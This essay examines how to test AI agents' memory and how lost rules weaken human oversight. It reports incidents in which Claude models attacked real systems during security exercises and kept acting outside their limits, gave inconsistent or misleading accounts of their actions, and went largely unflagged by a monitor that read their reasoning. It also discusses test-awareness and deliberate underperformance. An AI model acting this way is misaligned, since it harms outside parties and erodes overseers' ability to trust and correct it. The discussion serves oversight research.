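Nobody knows a real agent's true abilities, so Burden and colleagues tested their method on 30 synthetic agents. One team wrote a rule for each agent, such as "pass 95% of tasks without lava and 10% of tasks with it", and used it to generate results on 2,188 tasks. A second team saw only the results and had to work out what each agent could do. No agent moved around an arena, so this tests whether the method can recover known abilities, not whether real agents behave as the formula assumes.

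Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. These seven show where the method worked and where it didn't:

| How Team A designed the agent | Tasks passed | Object permanence, according to Team B | Weakness Team B found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | Yes | None |
| Fails when there is lava | 53% | Yes | Lava |
| Can't see small food | 59% | Yes | Poor eyesight |
| Favours the right | 63% | Low confidence | Favours the right |
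| Forgets during longer waits | 79% | Maybe | Memory, and slightly weak object permanence |
| Always goes to the last-seen place | 99% | Yes | None |
| Usually goes to the last-seen place | 94% | Yes | Slightly favours the left |

The second to fifth rows show "Achilles Heel" agents, which have object permanence but are weak in some other way. Team B said that six of the 11 Achilles Heel agents had object permanence, marked the other five "maybe" or "low confidence", and identified most of the weaknesses. The forgetful agent was harder to assess because Team B's model made object permanence depend on memory, so poor memory lowered the estimates for both abilities.

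Some mistakes came from missing information. One agent usually failed when the food was behind something bright green, but Team B's model didn't include colour, so it attributed the failures to a slight weakness with lava.

The last two rows are "Fraudster" agents, which follow the last-seen-place strategy. Team B wrongly credited both with object permanence. The strategy fails only in some of the rolling-ball tasks with a hidden ball, and there were 36 of those, less than 2% of the total. Burden and colleagues suggest giving such tasks more weight. That would help, but the task descriptions didn't record whether the ball was still where the agent had last seen it. Without that information, the model could at best show that the agent failed some tasks, not that it was following this strategy.

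The method's predictions were better than its account of the Fraudsters. For 21 of the 30 agents, it predicted success on new tasks more accurately than the agent's average did. For the more consistent Fraudster, both predictions were very accurate, because the new tasks came from the same set as the earlier ones and the agent passed nearly all of them. Neither prediction would be much use in a home where people often move things.

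Tests of real agents also need enough trials to estimate ability precisely. Burden and colleagues applied a simpler model to 68 entries to the Animal-AI Olympics, using 69 tasks. One agent passed 54% of the tasks, and they estimated its navigation ability at 2.5 on a scale that ended at 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The estimate was still very uncertain after 69 tasks, even though the model had only two abilities to estimate.

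### A mug in one of four boxes

A study with one narrow question can be much smaller, as long as most of its trials distinguish between the possible explanations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a household robot can find a mug that someone moved while it was hidden.

Four identical boxes stand on four marked spots on a shelf. The robot watches a person put a mug in one of them, close the lid and swap two of the boxes. The swap includes the mug's box on half the trials and only empty boxes on the other half, so the robot sees the same amount of activity either way. The boxes are opaque on half the trials and transparent on the rest. The robot then does a chore in another room for two minutes or an hour, comes back, and has to bring the mug after opening only one box.

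This gives eight conditions (hidden or visible, moved or unmoved, short or long delay), each with 12 versions. When the mug moves, its box can start in any of four places and swap with any of the three other boxes. When the mug stays put, its box can still start in any of the four places, and any of three pairs of empty boxes can be swapped. Running every version once makes each spot correct equally often.

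Suppose that when the mug is visible, the robot delivers it on 80% of trials and fumbles it on the rest. The expected scores are then:

| Boxes | Mug | Delay | Tracks the mug | Tracks it but sometimes forgets | Last-seen place | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Moved or not | Either | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Opaque | Not moved | 2 minutes | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Opaque | Not moved | 1 hour | 80% | 56% | 80% | 20% |
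| Opaque | Moved | 2 minutes | 80% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Opaque | Moved | 1 hour | 80% | 56% | 0% | 20% |
| Average of all eight conditions | | | 80% | 74% | 60% | 50% |

The forgetful robot loses the location on 40% of the hour-long trials and then guesses, so it picks the right box 70% of the time and delivers the mug 56% of the time. The robot in the next column is assumed to remember the last-seen place for the full hour. Its average of 60% is the same as that of a robot that tracks the mug perfectly but fumbles 40% of its deliveries, although the two would be easy to tell apart by their scores in the separate conditions.

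Running each version once gives 12 trials per condition and 96 in total. Researchers could count a condition as passed if the robot succeeds in at least seven of its 12 trials. At either delay, a robot that tracks the mug should pass both opaque conditions, one that relies on where it last saw the mug should pass only the unmoved one, and one that guesses should pass neither. With these numbers, the rule would misclassify a robot that tracks the mug about 4% of the time, and each of the other two less than 2% of the time.

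Detecting forgetting takes more trials. Researchers need about 59 opaque trials at each delay for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 56% at the usual 5% significance level. Running each version three times would provide 72, for a total of 288 trials. Researchers might also want to know whether the hour's delay lowers scores more when the mug has moved, perhaps because the robot falls back on the older location. Detecting a 24-point difference between the drops with and without a move would take about 120 trials per condition.

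Few real robots will follow one strategy every time, so researchers should also record which box the robot opens. When the mug has moved, a robot that guesses should make about a third of its wrong choices at the mug's old spot, while one that relies on where it last saw the mug should make all of them there. As in the simulated arena, recording the choice also keeps researchers from mistaking clumsiness for forgetting.

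Hour-long delays slow down testing in a real kitchen, but a simulation can run them faster. Restoring the same robot 12 times after a single hiding saves time but doesn't give 12 independent trials, because all the copies share whatever the robot noticed or missed when the mug went into the box.

### Looking for the mug inside the robot

If the robot opens the wrong box, its internal activity may show whether it still stored the right location. Researchers can check this with a probe, a small separate network trained to read a fact from that activity, like the classifiers that located the ball in the shell game. This kind of probe is unrelated to the probe trials used with animals.

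In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) describe a careful protocol for testing what a model remembers. They trained models to predict the views along recorded routes through the Memory Maze, a set of random mazes containing coloured objects. They then froze the models and trained a probe to read the layout of the walls from the models' internal state. Because the models were frozen, training the probe could not add the layout to their memory.

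A probe given the best model's state got 94.0% of a small maze right, but a probe given only the current view got 84.1%, and always guessing the same average layout scored 80.8%. So only the ten points or so above the current-view score are evidence of memory. In the largest maze, the best model's state gave the probe an advantage of just 1.8 points over the current view (80.5% to 78.7%). A probe given an untrained network's state did barely better than the average layout, which suggests that the probe was not reconstructing the maze by itself.

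These scores show what the models stored, but not whether poor memory was limiting an agent's performance. To test that, Pasukonis and colleagues gave a Dreamer agent extra training in predicting where the objects were. In the second-smallest maze, the number of objects it found per episode rose from 31.4 to 44.5, about the same as a person. Memory was probably the main limit, although the extra training may have helped the agent in other ways.

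Newer agents can store some facts in a form that is easy to decode. *CORA* (2026) describes an agent that had to remember whether its target was a ball or a key. A simple probe recovered the answer from the agent's final state with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for a Mamba-based agent.

But an agent may not use everything that a probe can read. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, studied Octo, a small robot model that receives the current camera image and the one before it. Their probe partly reconstructed the earlier scene, with a score of 0.389 where 1 is perfect. The score was at most 0.019 for the part of that scene that they couldn't predict from the current image, so nearly everything the probe had read about the earlier scene was also available in the current image.

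Liao and Cao then replaced Octo's internal record of the earlier image with one from another episode and measured how much the planned movement changed. Octo relied significantly more on the earlier image only when they blacked out the current one completely, not when they blurred it or covered part of it. By about halfway through the network, replacing the record had almost no effect on the movement, though a probe could still read the record. A second model, CronusVLA, used the earlier image routinely and relied on it less during a blackout.

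No robot moved in this study, and the two images came from ordinary tasks in which the current view was nearly always enough. The study therefore provides little evidence about remembering a mug's location for an hour, but the same two checks would work well in the mug test. The closed opaque boxes look the same wherever the mug is, so a probe that sees only the current image should be right 25% of the time. If a probe of the robot's memory does much better, the robot has kept the location somewhere. Researchers could then copy the memory from a trial with the mug on the left into a trial with the mug on the right, as the shell-game experiment did with recurrent memories. If the robot now goes left, it was using that memory, but if it still goes right, it may be relying on another record, such as its notes.

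Information can also get lost between recognising the answer and moving the arm. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) compares how clearly probes can read the correct answer from the part of a robot model that handles images and language and from the part that produces movements. A sharp drop from the first to the second would suggest that the model had identified the right box but that this information didn't reach the part that produces movements. Even then, *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) warns that a probe may be using information that the model itself can't use.

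### The model and everything around it

The mug test would measure the robot's model together with its harness, the software that selects the model's inputs, manages its memory and passes on its commands.

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the survival game Craftax in three formats. The model earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when it saw the map as a grid of symbols, 3.7% when it saw pictures and 0.3% when it read the game's original text description. Each figure is an average of only five games, but the gaps are large. As in *CheeseBench*, a low score in one format doesn't mean the model would do badly in another.

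They also compared a simple harness, which kept the whole conversation, with one that maintained a compact memory of plans, landmarks and recent actions. The second harness improved GPT-5.6 Terra's score and slightly improved Sol's, but GPT-5.6 Luna did better with the simple one. The second harness also included advice about the game, so even Terra's improvement can't be credited to memory alone.

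Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% on a coding benchmark when only the harness changed. By comparison, six leading models tested with the first harness were within 4.9 points of each other. The claim is probably too strong for models that differ a lot in ability. In Craftax, with the same memory harness and maximum reasoning effort, Sol averaged 15.8%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 51.4% in the one game it played.

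The harness also determines which memory failures are possible. *HEAMS* (2026) distinguishes between memory that a model must choose to use and memory that the harness saves and retrieves automatically. With the first kind, a robot can fail to find the mug because the model never recorded where the mug was. With the second, the harness may save the location but retrieve the wrong record.

Even tools unrelated to memory can change how an agent uses its memory. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports that two models playing puzzle games used their memory 17% and 24% less often once they could also write their own skills and tools.

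Zhang and colleagues recommend testing every model either with the same harness or with every harness. For the mug test, researchers could combine two models with two memory systems, which would take 384 trials at 12 per condition. If both models find the moved mug more often with the second system, that system is probably better for this task. If only one improves, the benefit depends on the combination, and the researchers should expect to repeat the test whenever the robot gets a new model or a new way of summarising its past.

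## What overseers need an agent to keep track of

A household robot can remember where a mug is but forget that its owner told it never to open the medicine cabinet. Oversight is people's ability to know what an agent is doing, instruct it, and correct or stop it. When an agent works for hours with nobody watching, oversight depends on the agent keeping track of four things. Versions of the earlier tests can measure how well it tracks each one.

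| What overseers rely on | Example of a failure | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent still holds its instructions and limits | The robot learns the rule about the cabinet in the morning and opens it in the evening | A delay test with a rule as the cue and compaction during the delay |
| Its picture of the world is current | It vacuums a bedroom where a child has since fallen asleep | Displacement tests and the shell game, where things change after the agent first sees them |
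| Its account of what it did matches the record | It reports that it locked the back door, but the video shows that it didn't | Unannounced questions, whose answers researchers compare with a recording |
| It signals when it has lost track | It guesses which of two pill bottles its owner asked for | Opt-out tests, where the agent can decline or ask for help |

Most of the evidence so far comes from software agents that send emails, write code or attack practice networks. A robot that runs on a language model could have the same problems, especially if its developers use compaction.

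### Rules that disappear from the summary

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, used what amounts to a delayed-response task to test whether rules survive compaction. An agent receives a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It then does unrelated work, and the harness replaces the long record with a summary. Finally, someone asks the agent to email a contract to an outside lawyer. Chen counted a violation only if the agent issued the forbidden command, regardless of what it said about the rule.

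Each of seven models faced nine tasks of this kind three times in each condition. The table shows how often they broke the rule.

| Model | Never given the rule | Rule in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
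| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The first column of figures is a no-history baseline. Models that had never seen the rule still happened to comply 53% of the time, so much of the 70% compliance after compaction doesn't require memory. The 30% violation rate is about what we would expect if a third of the summaries kept the rule and the models otherwise acted as if they had never been given it.

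Chen also had another language model judge whether the rule survived compaction. In 405 episodes, including some with deliberate attempts to make the summary lose the rule, the agents never broke a rule that had survived and broke 38% of those that had not. Chen adds that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek broke the rule more often after compaction than in its baseline. But that difference is only six episodes out of 27, and five of the seven models stayed below their baselines.

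Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for five arbitrary company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only six points for four rules against obvious dangers, such as deleting a live database or disclosing someone's social security number. Models are trained to refuse requests like these, so they often refuse even when they have lost the rule. A test that used only obvious dangers would therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

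To find out which model caused the failure, Chen had three models write summaries for one another. GLM-5.1 had seemed unaffected in the main experiment, but it broke the rule in 53% of episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. With GLM's summaries, no model broke the rule in more than 13% of episodes. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. This is a little too strong, because with the same DeepSeek summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of episodes and Claude in 33%.

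Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the 30% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

Chen's remedy is to store the rule separately and paste it back word for word after every compaction. This takes about 47 tokens and eliminated the violations in all seven models. The three models tested on permitted requests still completed 99% of them, so they weren't just refusing more often. Rules in the system message, which some harnesses never summarise, also survived. Both methods need a rule that someone can put into words, so neither covers a limit that an owner conveys only by frowning whenever the robot enters the study.

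A short summary can lose other information along with the rule. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared summaries that kept the rules with summaries that left them out. The agents did simulated office and computing jobs. In one job, the agent could prepare to return a faulty system to an earlier version but needed the release owner's approval before making the switch. A permitted way to handle each job was always available.

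In four of these jobs, the five models broke no rules in 100 runs with the full record or in 100 runs with a summary that kept the rules. With a summary that omitted the rules, they broke them in 87 of 100 runs. The researchers had picked these four from a set of ten because they produced many violations, and the rate across all ten was 62%. Because the researchers removed the rules on purpose, these figures show what agents do without the rules but not how often a summary loses them.

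Ying and colleagues also report that agents without the rules committed no violations unless a forbidden action was available, which is true by definition. Another experiment offers a more informative comparison. In the 600 runs where a forbidden action was available, agents broke the rules 55% of the time when the rules were missing and 9% of the time when they were intact. Forgetting through compaction can't explain the 9%, because those agents still had the rules in context.

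### Why the work survives and the rules don't

An agent that has forgotten its rules may still do its job well, so overseers who watch only its results won't notice. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents on tasks long enough to require repeated compaction. In one benchmark, an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. It must not copy the program or go online, and its version must be original work.

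The first summary left out 0.9 of these three rules on average, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, even though the models had instructions to include constraints that should persist. Once a rule is gone, later summaries have nothing to copy it from. Some of the rise may also come from the mix of models, since those that compacted most often may make up more of the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5.

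Yet the performance of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the researchers made compaction more frequent, at least on the two benchmarks with clear enough results. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the files, which act as an external memory. After a compaction, the agent can open its half-written program and see what it has done and what remains. But the ban on going online exists only in the agent's context, so reading the program's code would not remind the agent of it.

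The same pattern appeared in 269 instructions from 44 coding sessions with real users. Compaction lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. If a robot's memory works similarly, the robot may finish tidying the kitchen because it can see the dirty plates, but forget that it was told to stay out of the study.

The study doesn't show that losing the rules made agents cheat, because in these runs the cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues point out that the cheating could even have caused the loss, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it in its summary.

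In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) check summaries while the agent works. The agent continues with its full record while another process writes the summary, and a language model then checks whether the summary contains what the agent used in its next few steps. About 90% of the harmful summaries they found left something out. Others changed the task. One told the agent to remove a function everywhere, when it was supposed to remove the function from one file and keep it in another.

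This check works best for information that the agent needs soon. Between 88% and 100% of the errors, depending on the type of task, first affected the agent's behaviour within three steps. A rule against emailing outsiders may not matter for another thousand steps, so a summary could omit it and still pass the check.

### Missing the evidence or acting anyway

An agent can also act on an outdated or false picture of the world. It may have missed the evidence that the picture was wrong, or it may have registered that evidence and not changed its behavior. Better perception or memory could fix the first problem but not the second.

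Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides evidence of both. The AI company examined four incidents in which its Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The evaluators had told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic is judging its own models, though it has agreed to give the independent evaluator METR access for an investigation.

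Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as simulated. To test whether it could have identified the internet as real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems, while the model had clearly done so for only 1% during the incident.

Those two figures exaggerate the gap, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model wrote freely and did not address the question in 27% of cases. But in 72% of cases it described the evidence as part of the simulation. So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but usually misread it in the middle of its task.

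In a further experiment, Anthropic replayed the episode from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

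Claude Opus 4.7 is an even clearer case of acting anyway. It attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic questioned it at various points in the attack, it said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission 75% of the time. It was accurate enough about the world but wrong about its own limits, which it almost never checked. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years hardly changed how often it accessed the company's system (69% without, 67% with). A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit message from the user cut it to zero.

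Mythos 5 also shows how quickly a limit can lose its effect even when the text is still there. Anthropic inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in 55%, 45% and 40% when one, two or three of its own turns followed the reminder.

The reminder was still in the context window, so the model had not lost it, even though these figures look like a forgetting curve. Anthropic suspects that the model's own activity created momentum. Chen's models never broke a rule that was in their context, but they had not already started doing what it prohibited. Pasting a rule back after compaction may therefore be less effective when an agent has already started breaking it.

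### Comparing the agent's account with the record

Overseers often learn what an agent did by reading its account or asking it questions. In July 2026, Anthropic explained the first three incidents as operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation, relying heavily on what the models had written. In September, it said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements.

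Mythos 5's answers depended on when and how Anthropic asked. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and almost to zero after the first compaction, then rose to about 40% after the second. A new summary can evidently make an agent either more or less likely to acknowledge that its actions might have real effects. The model was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that the operators would not see its answer (27% compared with 13%).

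Its answers could also contradict each other. When it conceded some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

An inaccurate account can mislead an automated overseer too. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor, another language model that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcript included its written reasoning, and about 50% when it included only the actions and their results. But hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, because in another of the incidents the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. A monitor would do better to judge the actions alone first and then check the reasoning for anything that contradicts them.

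UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a different mismatch in its tests of whether models sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading given its own reasoning. This mismatch is more worrying than a memory error because the model's reasoning suggests it had accurate information.

Questioning saved copies of a robot, as with the two drawers, can show whether the robot lost a piece of information. If its stored record still shows that it left the back door unlocked, but it reports having locked the door, the false report is probably not due to forgetting.

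### Giving the agent a way to stop

An agent can signal that it has lost track only if someone has given it a way to do so and responds when it does. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but an error in the harness stopped the command from working. It tried to abort seven more times. Between attempts, it broke into another organisation's system, which it took to be part of the exercise.

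An unreleased research model also lost its target when the target machine shut down on schedule. The model searched for the target and attacked a real company's system. Anthropic replayed this run with instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model ended the task within four turns in every replay that started when the target disappeared. It ended the task within ten turns in 40% of the replays that started later, when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real.

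This resembles the monkeys' opt-out test, run first without the option to decline and then with it. The original run was a forced test, so it couldn't show whether the model would rather have stopped. But a missing target is an obvious problem, like a trial with no sample, and neither case shows that a model can notice when its own memory is out of date.

### What else a good memory is useful for

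DeChant (2025) argues in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that episodic memory brings both benefits and risks. Better memory may therefore add risks even if it reduces the dangers of lost rules and false beliefs.

An agent's memories are useful mainly because people can't watch everything it does, so they will have to rely on those memories to learn what it did and why. Memories may also be easier to control than an agent's other knowledge. An agent with internet access can look up almost anything, but its own history isn't published anywhere, so overseers can choose which parts to withhold from it.

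The same ability also creates risks. To keep up a lie more complicated than a flat denial, an agent has to remember what it did and what it has told people. The agent could also learn when safety audits happen and what they cover. Even a well-meaning agent might misuse a memory. A robot that once saw its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour might later let itself into the neighbour's flat, without realising that the owner had asked first.

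DeChant's paper relies more on arguments than on experimental results. In one experiment it cites, GPT-4 was under pressure to act illegally in a simulation and deceived people roughly three times as often when it had a scratchpad. A scratchpad also gives a model room to reason, so the result is weak evidence about memory in particular.

DeChant proposes that people should be able to interpret an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and that the agent should not be able to edit them. Compaction conflicts with the last principle when the agent writes its own summary and the harness discards the original. Keeping a full copy where the agent can't access it would solve this, and would give overseers a complete record without giving the agent a better memory than its job requires.

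There is still a serious objection to making agents better at keeping track of things. An agent with aims its overseers would reject could use an accurate memory of its limits, its surroundings and its own earlier statements to avoid getting caught. It would pass the same memory tests as a cooperative agent, so overseers couldn't use those tests to tell the two apart.

Whether better tracking helps overseers therefore depends on why agents go wrong. In Ying and colleagues' ten jobs, restoring the rules reduced violations from 62% to zero, so the models mostly complied when they knew the limits. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. On this evidence, helping current agents retain their rules probably makes them safer. The case is weaker for more capable agents, partly because an agent good at hiding its aims would leave less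 evidence of them.

### If the agent recognises the test

An agent may behave well only because it has detected that it is in a test. In the security incidents, Mythos 5 instead mistook the real world for a test and treated that as permission for its actions. In either case, a model's behaviour in a simulation may not predict its behaviour elsewhere.

When Anthropic recreated the security exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after saying that the environment was fake. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would have done in a real one.

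The same uncertainty arose from a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible reasons are improved training and awareness of being tested. UK AISI has also warned that its current methods might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success.

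An agent that realises it is being tested can distort a memory test less easily than a test of good behaviour. If a robot has lost track of a mug, recognising the test won't help it find the mug. It could still take unusually careful notes if it recognises the test early enough, or fail on purpose to seem less capable. Researchers can make both less likely by placing the test among ordinary chores, and can check for extra note-taking by comparing the length of the robot's notes on test days and other days.

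### Remembering a rule and keeping it

Suppose a robot told not to open the medicine cabinet still avoids it after ten compactions, while copies that were never given the rule open it freely. Its overseers could reasonably expect the robot to remember similar rules through a similar day's work with the same model and harness. If it later opened the cabinet under those conditions, they would have good reason to look for a cause other than forgetting.

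Overseers could not conclude that the robot will obey a rule when breaking the rule would help it finish a job. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company, and some of Ying and colleagues' agents broke rules that were in plain view. Overseers also could not trust the robot's reports in every situation, since an agent that remembers exactly what it did is also well placed to lie about it.

A variation on the moved-mug test could examine both memory and obedience. The owner puts the mug in the medicine cabinet, which the robot has been told never to open, and asks the robot to fetch it. The robot should ask for permission. In separate trials, researchers could give the rule a minute before the request, give it in the morning and make the request that evening after several compactions, or give no rule. If the robot opens the cabinet a minute after hearing the rule, it probably misunderstood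 or disregarded the rule. If it asks for permission after a minute but opens the cabinet in the evening, either the rule was lost or it no longer had any effect. Repeating the evening trial with the rule pasted back into the robot's context would help show which.
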